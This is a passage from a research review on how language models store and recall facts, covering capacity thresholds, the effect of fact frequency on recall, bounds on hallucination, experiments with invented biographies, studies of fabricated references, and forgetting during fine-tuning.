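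The table extends this example to larger models trained on the same corpus. The last column uses the exponent of 1.152 that Gu and colleagues later measured.

| Capacity | Occurrences needed, predicted exponent | Occurrences needed, measured exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 times | 411 | 450 |
| 10 times | 52 | 70 |
| 100 times | 3 | 5 |

Storing facts that occur only once would take about 220 times the original capacity with the predicted exponent and about 400 times with the measured one. Even with that capacity, a real model would probably fail to learn many of them, because training is unlikely to store a fact after one exposure. The calculation also assumes that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If Basareh and colleagues are right that it does not, the knapsack argument still holds, but the threshold would depend differently on model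 size.

### Tests with invented biographies

To test the theory, Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into FineWeb-Edu and trained models from the Pythia family on the mixture. They then measured prompted recall by giving each model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checking whether it completed the sentence with exactly the right value.

The main experiments used models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. At a fixed mixing ratio, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then quickly rose above 60%. At a higher ratio, this rise occurred at a smaller model size.

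Changing the mixing ratio at a fixed model size had a similar effect. The table gives the accuracy of 70-million-parameter models, averaged over three runs, after training on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. Random guessing among the possible values would score 0.44%.

| Share of tokens from biographies | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
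| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

When models with 410 million parameters were trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, accuracy was near zero at ratios up to 30% and reached about 80% at 40%. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained more briefly on fewer biographies. The change also appeared in the prediction loss, so it is not merely a result of the accuracy measure counting almost correct answers as wrong.

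To test whether the models only needed more training, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times as long at a ratio of 20%, to about 3,000 exposures per biography. They trained the 410-million-parameter model four times as long, to about 200 exposures. Accuracy remained near zero in both cases.

They also measured how long the smaller model took to reach a given accuracy at different ratios. At ratios above 40%, halving the ratio roughly doubled the training time, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, the time grew much faster. At a ratio of 25%, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice the time predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios.

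Allen-Zhu and Li's models, by contrast, recovered most of their losses with longer training. The competing text probably explains the difference. Web text contains patterns that improve many predictions, so it can permanently take up capacity that the biographies would need. Allen-Zhu and Li's competing text, biographies of 100 million people, contains little worth storing beyond its sentence patterns, because each person comes up so rarely. It seems to slow the learning of useful facts more than it takes up capacity. The knapsack argument also does not explain why marking the source helps, since a marker leaves the frequency of every fact unchanged. Both results suggest that how training proceeds matters as well as the final allocation of capacity.

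To measure the threshold for individual facts, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, with frequency falling steeply from the first group to the last. Together, the biographies made up 1% of the training tokens. For each model size, they defined the threshold as the frequency of the first group with an accuracy below 80%. The threshold fell with model size as a power law with an exponent of 1.152, compared with the predicted 1.283.

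The agreement is good, given that the theory derives the exponent from the loss on web text alone. Still, the invented facts all have the same form, and Gu and colleagues could not repeat every experiment because of the cost. They expect less abrupt changes in real collections such as Wikipedia, where some facts are harder to learn than others.

### The check on open models

Gu and colleagues also looked for the threshold in existing base models from the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families. They used PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions built from Wikidata. They did not know how often each fact occurred in training, so they used the monthly page views of the relevant Wikipedia article instead. For each model, they looked for the lowest popularity level above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly.

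Within each family, this popularity threshold generally fell as model size increased, following an approximately straight line on logarithmic scales, as a power law predicts. The slope differed between families. Gu and colleagues also fitted a single line to 30 models from several families. It fitted reasonably well and predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which were not used in the fit.

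These results fit the theory, but they are a weaker test of it than the invented biographies. Mozafari and colleagues' counts showed that page views hardly track training frequency among the rarest entities. Page views also measure interest in an entity rather than how often a given fact about it appears in the training data. The thresholds are imprecise too. When Gu and colleagues used the fitted line to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

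### Why a missing fact becomes a false statement

Limited capacity also helps explain why a model that hasn't stored a person's birthday still gives a date. The general pattern, that a date goes there, takes little capacity to store and helps with every person, so a model learns it long before it learns individual birthdays. In Gu and colleagues' results, a 410-million-parameter model that had seen no biographies never completed a sentence correctly. After training with 10% biographies, still well below the threshold, it named the right field of study 1.01% of the time, about what random guessing among the 100 possible fields would score (1%). It had apparently learned that a field of study belongs there, but not which field each person had studied.

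Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, argue that limited capacity leads models to make false statements because facts are rare among plausible statements. They treat a model as a system that accepts or rejects statements. If it has too little memory to record exactly which statements are true, it tends to accept many false ones as well.

Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, calculate how many it must accept. They assume that truth follows no pattern, that training includes every fact, and that falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. If the model's scores carry R bits of information per fact about which statements are true, and the model accepts every fact, then

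share of falsehoods accepted ≥ 1/2^R

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts at least one falsehood in 1,024. If there are a million plausible falsehoods for every fact, that is a minimum of almost 1,000 accepted falsehoods per fact. With 20 bits per fact, the minimum falls to about one.

A model can make fewer false statements by withholding some true ones. If it accepts only half of the facts, then with the same 10 bits the minimum falls to one accepted falsehood in about 4 million, or one for every four facts in this example. But a stricter cutoff alone does not give the model the information to separate all the facts from the falsehoods. Xu and colleagues show that this holds even when the model saw every fact in training, so that the missing mass is zero.

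The analysis also extends to worlds with general rules, from which a model can infer facts it has not seen. Storing these rules also uses capacity, so a model can learn them accurately and perform about as well on new examples as on its training data, but lack the capacity to store facts that don't follow from any rule.

### Missing facts and lost facts

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine the two explanations for a model that must answer questions. They assume that each question has K equally likely answers and that users ask all the questions equally often. They prove that

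error rate ≥ share seen × recall error + share unseen × (1 − 1/K)

The recall error is the lowest possible error rate on questions whose answers occurred in training. It is zero if the model has at least log₂ K bits of memory per question, and it rises to 1 − 1/K, the error rate of random guessing, as that memory falls to zero.

For example, suppose there are 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, and a model has 160 bits of memory. If training covers the answers to 50 questions, the model can recall them with an error rate of 1.1%, but it has to guess the rest, so its overall error rate is at least 89.1%. If training covers the answers to 2,000 questions, the minimum overall error rate drops to 85.5%, but the error rate on the answers it saw rises to at least 78.7%.

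This second figure assumes that the model spreads its memory evenly over all its training facts. It could instead store about 48 answers perfectly and none of the others, in which case more training facts would not make the stored ones less reliable. Gu and colleagues' ideal learner is similarly selective, storing only the facts above the threshold.

Wang, Xu and Guo tested their account on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They kept the original parameters fixed and taught the model invented facts through small sets of extra parameters. As the number of facts grew, the model made more errors on them, though larger sets delayed the rise. On people whose facts it had not been taught, its error rate stayed near 90%, the rate for guessing among ten answers.

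The town of 6,200 people shows how much the two causes can differ in size. After 10,000 mentions, about 1,240 people have never been mentioned, 1,990 have been mentioned once, 1,610 twice and 1,360 three or more times. A model that stored every birthday it saw would still have to guess for the 20% who were never mentioned. A smaller model that stored only birthdays mentioned at least three times would have to guess for 78%. Of those 78 percentage points, 20 come from the missing mass and 58 from the model's failure to store birthdays it saw.

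Unlike the monofact bound, the capacity account explains errors on facts with hundreds or thousands of exposures, such as invented references to well-documented books. It also explains why larger models trained on similar data know more rare facts, although the monofact rate of the data has not changed. And it predicts which facts a model will lack, while the monofact bound gives only a minimum error rate.

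The monofact bound covers errors that no amount of capacity can prevent, such as errors about the townspeople who are never mentioned. The monofact rate estimates how common such facts are, which the threshold formula does not do.

### What a threshold implies for changing the data

Under this theory, copying the whole corpus should not help a fully trained model either, because the threshold depends on each fact's share of the text. Gu and colleagues confirmed that frequency per token matters by varying the number of examples in each training step. This changed how often a fact occurred per step but not per token, and the results stayed much the same.

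Repeating chosen facts can lift them above the threshold, but it also reduces the share of all other text, so facts that were just above the threshold may fall below it. Dropping some facts can make room for more exposures to the rest. Gu and colleagues tried this by discarding part of their biography data, and they also tried rewriting facts compactly. Ye and colleagues, whom Xu and colleagues cite, studied pruning the training data.

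Deduplication may raise some facts above the threshold and drop others below it, because it changes each fact's share of the training data. For example, cutting FineWeb-Edu to about a sixth of its size with MinHash makes the share of any fact that lost no copies about six times as large. A fact that went from 60 copies to one ends up with about a tenth of its former share. The threshold may also move, because the remaining text is more varied and may contain more patterns worth storing.

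## Observation of trained models: fact frequency and correct answers

Statistical theory and capacity theory both predict that models do badly on rare facts. Researchers can check this on models trained on ordinary text by counting how often each fact occurs in the corpus and then asking the model about it. On average, accuracy rises steadily with frequency, but frequency is a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular fact right. Most of these studies are correlational, so they cannot show how changing a fact's frequency would affect accuracy.

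### Counting the documents that state a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made one of the first large counts of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To do this, they ran entity-recognition software on 2.1 terabytes of text for about three weeks.

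They then tested models with public training data on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest model, BLOOM (176 billion parameters), rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant training documents to more than 55% for questions with about 10,000.

The count is rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without stating where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Ten matching documents may therefore state the fact only three or four times. Counting documents about just one of the entities, Dante or Florence, works even less well, because that count no longer predicted accuracy when the two entities occurred together fewer than five times.

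Questions about rare facts might simply be harder. To test this, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered Natural Questions when they had the relevant text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This suggests that the rare questions are clearly worded, but it doesn't rule out that the answers to common questions are easier to guess.

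Kandpal and colleagues obtained stronger evidence by retraining a model. They first trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then sampled 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus), and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model could seldom answer those anyway. The deleted documents were therefore responsible for many of the correct answers about common facts. Because the experiment only removed documents, it did not test how much a few more mentions of a rare fact would improve accuracy.

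They also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Extending that trend gives an estimate of about a quadrillion parameters, more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The estimate assumes that only size changes, so it is a poor guide to models trained on different data or with newer methods. Still, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes failures on rare knowledge as persisting even as models have grown.

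Adding more web text may not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues compared five corpora and found that questions with many relevant documents in one corpus tended to have many in the others (rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97). A second corpus therefore mostly repeats facts already common in the first.

### Averages and single facts

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an even closer relationship in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*. They tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted how often the two entities in each fact occurred together in the model's training corpus. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93.

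A probability of this kind is the share of correct answers among facts of similar frequency, so it hides differences between those facts. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict whether the model would answer correctly for each fact. For English, the best rule was to predict a correct answer if at least 108 documents mentioned both entities. This rule was right for 82% of the facts, but always predicting a correct answer would have been right for about 80%, because the model answered that share of the English questions correctly.

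Some of the exceptions were facts that the model recalled in Catalan or French even though they were rare in those languages, apparently because it had learned them from English text. This transfer was limited and mostly involved names. Counting how often a fact appears in one language can therefore miss text in other languages that helped the model learn it.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, improved on simple counts by considering how common each name is. "Apple" occurs in so many contexts that the company's headquarters should be harder to learn than NVIDIA's, even if equally many documents state the two locations. For a subject s and an answer o, they calculate

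I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log₂ [P(s, o) ÷ (P(s) × P(o))]

where P(s, o) is the share of documents that mention both, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that mention each one. Suppose that 100 out of a million documents mention both a company and its home city, and that 1,000 mention the city. If 200 documents mention the company, the logarithm is about 9.0. If 20,000 do, it is only 2.3, so the second company's score is about a quarter of the first's.

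Jiang and colleagues tested the score on 12,671 facts and 24 models ranging from 14 million to 176 billion parameters. They took the logarithm of I, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and adjusted it for model size. For Pythia-12B, the number of shared documents explained 60% of the variation in accuracy, and the new score explained 86%. Nearly all the improvement came from accounting for how common the names are. The adjustment for size makes little difference. A fact with a score of 0.5 before the adjustment gets 0.486 for a model with 14 million parameters and 0.490 for one with 12 billion.

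These percentages also come from averages over groups of facts. For individual facts, the typical error (root mean square) was about 30 percentage points with shared documents alone and 27 with the new score. The score is therefore useful for predicting how well a model will do on a category of facts, but much less useful for predicting whether it will know a particular one.

Even at the highest score, four of the larger models were only 53% to 63% accurate. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a limit on how much pretraining alone can store. The low accuracy may be partly due to the test, however. Each model had to complete 20 wordings of every fact, with some randomness in its choice of words, so it could give many wrong completions even for a fact it had stored.

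Word frequency predicts correct answers even less well than fact frequency does. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, searched the 1.3 trillion tokens of the RedPajama corpus for short word sequences from questions and from the answers of models trained on it. On open-ended questions, the frequency of the question's wording in the corpus separated correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer's question had the more common wording about 60% of the time. The probability the model gave its own answer was better at separating correct from incorrect answers.

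Very common answers were often wrong. A name like "Paris" occurs in a huge number of documents unrelated to the question, so its frequency is weak evidence that the corpus states the fact.

### Timing, names and popularity

Two facts can occur equally often but at different points in training. Gottesman and colleagues tested their largest model, with a billion parameters, every 20,000 training steps. They recorded which facts had occurred since the previous test and whether the model had learned or forgotten them.

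The model learned more of the frequent facts, but it also forgot more of them. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that occurred more than 1,000 times in an interval, and learned 8% of those that occurred one to ten times. It probably forgot a smaller share of the rare facts partly because it had learned few of them. The timing also differed by kind of fact. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religions between steps 60,000 and 80,000. These gains and losses can't be seen by testing only the finished model.

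How a text refers to entities may also affect whether a model answers correctly. Among facts that occurred more than 1,000 times, those the model got right were more often stated with the full names of both entities, rather than with phrases such as "the team" or "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference because all their mentions used full names. Gottesman and colleagues did not retrain the model with different wording, so the full names may simply come from articles that state the facts more clearly.

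Popularity is an even less direct measure. Gottesman and colleagues compared several predictors of accuracy on PopQA, the question set that Gu and colleagues used to look for a threshold frequency. The number of passages mentioning both entities predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views did, including for models trained on much more than Wikipedia.

When models are trained on different corpora, it can be hard to tell whether a difference in their results comes from the model or the corpus. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, avoided this problem by training eight small models, of four designs, on the same Wikipedia text. All eight scored between 79% and 89% on facts that occurred in at least 1,024 sentences. On rarer facts, they scored between 26% and 33%, and the larger model of each design did better than the smaller one.

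Gottesman and colleagues found almost the opposite effect of size. Increasing the model from 170 million to a billion parameters helped mainly with facts that occurred in at least 100 passages and did little for rarer ones. The tests may explain the difference. Christoph and colleagues had each model rank a list of possible answers, and partial knowledge can be enough to rank the right one first. Gottesman and colleagues had the model produce the answer without a list. As models grow, they may therefore become able to pick out rare facts from a list before they can produce them unaided.

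### Invented scholarly references

References are convenient for studying hallucination because researchers can look up whether a publication exists. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and received 8,913 references. They scored each one from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real publication and how relevant it was to the topic. They used the number of works about each topic in OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly publications, as a measure of how often the topic occurs in training data.

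In 37 of the 38 models, scores tended to be higher for topics with more works. Smith and colleagues then fitted a formula to 16 models with known sizes:

score = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The table shows the formula's scores.

| Works on the topic | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
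|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1.2 million | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.81 |

According to the formula, multiplying a model's parameters by ten raises its score as much as multiplying the number of works on a topic by about 1,600. The formula explains 60% of the variation in scores. Model size accounts for 42 percentage points and topic frequency for the other 18.

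Smith and colleagues did not have the models' training corpora, and the number of works on a topic is a poor proxy for how often a fact is repeated, because additional works mostly add new facts instead of restating old ones. The task is also harder for smaller topics. A model asked about climate change can list ten famous papers out of 1.2 million, but a model asked about preventing school dropout in rural areas has to find ten out of only 32. Some of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore come from the number of correct answers available.

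Comparisons based on citation counts depend less on the topic. The real papers that Llama 3.1 recalled had a median of 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. This fits capacity theory's prediction that larger models store progressively rarer facts.

The smallest models had learned the general pattern of a reference but not the individual papers, so they filled in common names and titles. Llama 3.2, with a billion parameters, gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years. Qwen3-8B used only 62 first-author surnames in 236 references, and "Smith" appeared under every topic.

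The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on both, though the rounded coefficients they publish give about 33 trillion. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the models used to fit the curve, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters.

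The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, the service that checked the references. His co-authors tested it on 288 references and found that it accepted no invented ones but failed to confirm 17 real ones that contained errors.

Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, used citation counts to measure frequency. He asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and looked up the results in Google Scholar. Of the 100 papers, 19 did not exist. For the other 81, the similarity between the model's version and the true reference rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). Above about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the reference almost word for word.

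This correlation leaves out the 19 invented papers, because a paper that doesn't exist has no citations. It therefore shows that GPT-4.1 gets the details of highly cited papers right more often, but it is weaker evidence of when the model invents a paper. A little-cited paper also enters the sample only if the model suggests it.

A paper with 1,000 citations did not necessarily appear 1,000 times in the training data, because some citing papers may be missing and others may occur in several copies. Niimi also collected the counts in October 2025, but the model's training data ended in June 2024, so the counts for recent papers include citations that were not in the training data. Developers therefore cannot use the threshold to decide how often to repeat a fact.

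### Medical codes that hardly depend on frequency

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between frequency and hallucination. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to match marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries to codes from SNOMED CT, a standard list that gives each medical concept a number. Between 14% and 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist in the current US edition.

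The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of nonexistent codes was −0.0386. Rarer concepts had slightly more hallucinations, but frequency explained only about 0.15% of the variation. Some of the worst results came from abbreviations for routine blood tests, such as MCV, a measure of red blood cell size.

Born and colleagues took the frequencies from 100,000 discharge summaries rather than from training data. They used software to label the concepts in the summaries, then counted the labels. This measures how often doctors write about a concept. To learn its code, a model needs text that gives the term and the code together, as a published code list would. A blood test can be in nearly every hospital record while its code is rare on the web. The results show that a familiar concept doesn't guarantee a correct code, but the study does not test whether models better recall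 the codes they saw more often in training.

The hallucination measure is also narrow, because it counts only codes that do not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct code 45% of the time and a nonexistent one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its answers were real codes for the wrong concept. For GPT-5.2, about 56% were real codes for the wrong concept. Frequency could affect these wrong-concept errors without changing the number of nonexistent codes. Some of the nonexistent codes had causes other than missing knowledge. GPT-5.2 sometimes used a different coding system, and a few percent of the models' codes were real ones that SNOMED CT had since retired.

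The three models produced nonexistent codes slightly more often for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. Born and colleagues suggest that general codes occur more often in training data, which would fit the other studies, but they could not check this. A proper test would require counting the training documents that contain both a term and its code, which outsiders cannot do for these models.

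### Not knowing and guessing

In many of these studies, models had little opportunity to decline to answer. Smith and colleagues told the models to provide a list and nothing else, and Niimi's prompt required complete entries in a fixed format, although the model could leave individual fields blank. A released model can also answer "I don't know", so the number of false statements its users see depends on how often it guesses as well as on what it has stored.

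Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures accuracy and hallucination separately on AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on a broad range of topics. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer.

This rate varies widely among leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. In October, the company had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

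A model's rate alone does not show how many facts it has learned. GPT-6.2 Astra had a high rate but also the second-highest accuracy of all models, behind Claude Fable 5.2. In September, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, and the highest accuracy, 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1.

The separation is imperfect. A lucky guess counts as knowledge, and a model that has stored an answer but declines to give it is scored as lacking it. The most accurate models are also left with the hardest questions, so their rates are calculated on different questions from weaker models' rates.

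The size of the differences in guessing rates matters when trying to reduce hallucination by changing the training data. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, giving 236 false answers. If more exposure to the facts in training raises the number of correct answers to 700, the number of false answers falls to 177. If the model instead learns nothing new but guesses on only 4% of the questions it can't answer, the number falls to 16. So if one released model makes fewer false statements than another, that alone doesn't show that it has better training data.

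## Controlled experiments with invented facts: exposures, wording, skew and forgetting

In ordinary training text, common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency, and nobody can count exposures exactly. Researchers avoid both problems by training models on invented people and events. No other text mentions these, so they can decide how often each fact occurs, in what wording and when. Their experiments confirm that frequency affects recall. They also show that after the same number of exposures, a model may be able to answer nearly all questions about a set of facts or hardly any, depending on how the training text worded those facts.

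### Facts that exist nowhere else

In *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) tested BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. BERT could complete both "Indonesia's capital is" and "is the capital of Indonesia". It might have inferred one from the other or memorised both, since Google listed 54,800 results for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for the reverse wording.

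They therefore trained a very small version of BERT on 800,000 random facts made of artificial symbols. Of these, 8,000 occurred once, another 8,000 twice, and so on up to 100 times. The model recalled about 80% of the facts that occurred 100 times and almost none of those that occurred fewer than 15 times. Frequency must explain this difference, because the groups differed in no other way.

In a second experiment, some facts followed a pattern shared by a group of entities, as "sparrows can fly" does for birds, and others were exceptions. When each fact occurred once, the model recalled all the facts that fit the pattern and about 80% of the exceptions. When each exception occurred ten times, it recalled all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the other facts fell to about 90%. Repeating some facts had displaced others, probably because the model was so small.

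More recent experiments insert text into ordinary pretraining data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted biographies, book passages and test questions. They found that memorization depends on a text's frequency relative to corpus size, so the same number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus.

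### Five wordings instead of one

In 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether a model that has memorised a text can answer questions about it. They first trained small models only on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one fact per sentence, such as a birth date or an employer. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller set of questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them with questions about the other half.

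When each person had a single, fixed biography, the model learned the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact from the preceding text with over 99% accuracy. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model also failed, even after 1,350 exposures per person. The table shows how the result changed with the variety of the texts.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
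|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the order shuffled for each person | 4.4% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

Training was equally long in every case and gave the model about 540 exposures per person. With five versions, it saw each version about 108 times. The improvement therefore came from variety rather than more exposures.

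To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict the facts from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. When each person had one fixed biography, a classifier predicted the employer correctly 2.4% of the time from activations just before the previous fact, and 99.5% of the time from activations just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to the whole sequence of earlier sentences instead of to the person. A question contains the name but not those sentences, so the model could not retrieve the answer. Birth dates were a partial exception, with 33% of answers correct, because they always came directly after the name. When each person had five biographies with the facts in different orders, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

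If this result also holds for web text, exact copies are the least useful kind of repetition for recall. In the Ilse Varrando example, a second copy of the encyclopedia entry repeats the same context, while the newspaper interview links her name to her birthday in a new context. Removing only the copy should therefore do little harm. Removing translations as well may do more harm, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%.

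Varied wording is not always necessary, however. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one biography per person. Questions and answers made up 80% of the training tokens in that experiment, far more than in an ordinary corpus.

Varied text about other people can also help. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy for the original 100,000 people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With a second set of biographies, written by a language model in a more natural style, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The benefit was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats, and adding Wikipedia articles and books instead of celebrities did not solve the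 problem.

The celebrity experiment suggests that a model can learn from well-covered people to link facts to names, and then do the same for people it has read about in only one wording. *Facts in Stats* (2025) therefore seems to go too far when it summarises this line of research as showing that recall requires varied exposure to each fact. Models trained on the web see varied text about a great many people, so they would probably handle a fact that occurs only in exact copies better than the 9.7% suggests.

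### When it helps for some people to recur more often

The celebrity experiment changed both how often some people appeared and how varied their biographies were. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, separated the two. They composed a new biography every time a person came up, choosing from 20 wordings for each fact and shuffling the order. They then tested the model on five other wordings. Most of their models had 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The models learned in three phases.

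1. The model quickly learned which answers are possible and how common each one is.
2. Its performance then stayed on a plateau, where it predicted facts no better than an ideal model that knows nothing about individuals. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.
3. It began to learn which facts belong to which person.

The model seems to need the plateau to develop a way of looking facts up. During this phase, attention, which determines how much each earlier token affects a prediction, focused increasingly on the person's name. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

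These patterns work for everyone, so the model can learn them from a few people who recur often. Zucchet and colleagues varied the skew by making the probability of the i-th most common person proportional to 1/i^α. Everyone is equally common when α = 0, while at α = 1 the most common person appears twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. With more skew, it lengthened again, probably because the model overfitted to the few most common people. For 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 2,300 times as often as the rarest.

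After the plateau, in the third phase, equal frequencies are best because the model learns the least frequent people most slowly, and they make up most of the population. The best overall skew therefore depends on how much of the training the plateau takes up. The best skew increased with the number of people and decreased with the length of training.

The standard run had 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or only 32 exposures for each of 64,000 people. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had hundreds per person. So the benefit of skew may be limited to facts that appear only a few times in training.

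Changing the mix during training avoids the tradeoff. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a subset of the people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people in total, it learned 94.92% of the facts. Training on fewer people throughout worked much less well. A model trained on only 83,000 people learned 97.72% of the facts about them, but that is just 63.26% of the facts about all 128,000.

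It is less clear whether developers could use this schedule. Zucchet and colleagues chose the best of several settings and ran most of these experiments only once per setting. Real corpora are also already heavily skewed, so an ordinary model may pass this plateau early in pretraining without extra repetition.

### When confident errors begin

During the plateau, the model spreads probability over all possible answers. Zucchet and colleagues drew birthplaces from a list of 800 cities, so an ideal model that knew nothing about individual people would give each city a probability of 1/800. They tracked the model's predictions for 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, as the model began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also began to give high probabilities to wrong answers about the unseen people.

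The model's answers about these people were unreliable at every stage, but its confidence in them changed. A system that withholds low-probability answers would have withheld nearly all of these answers during the plateau but let some false ones through later. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, but these results show that a model can become miscalibrated without making fewer errors.

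The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had seen, so its confidence could help detect some of the errors. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this gap could shrink as the number of people grows, because a model of fixed size would be less able to distinguish unfamiliar names from familiar ones.

### Adding facts after pretraining

Fine-tuning a model on new facts can damage its knowledge of facts it learned in pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model trained on biographies of 64,000 people on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, it became much worse at predicting facts about the original people, while it had learned very little about the new ones. The damage increased with the number of new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the final loss of knowledge but did not prevent the initial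 drop.

Fine-tuning on people who were rare in pretraining did not cause a rapid drop in performance on what the model had already learned. In one experiment, 8,000 of 128,000 people appeared eight times as often as the rest. After pretraining, the model predicted about 50% of the facts about the other 120,000 correctly, and fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70%. A few exposures during pretraining can therefore make a fact easier to learn later, even if the model doesn't yet recall it.

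Attention patterns changed little during fine-tuning, and a small network without attention showed the same drop. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the new facts disrupt the model's feed-forward layers, which store the links between names and facts.

Learning new facts seems to cause more forgetting when the new names are similar to the old ones inside the model. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that even after a million new facts about random identifiers, which have little in common with real names, recall of old facts fell by at most 4 percentage points. With meaningful names, forgetting grew sharply with the number of new facts.

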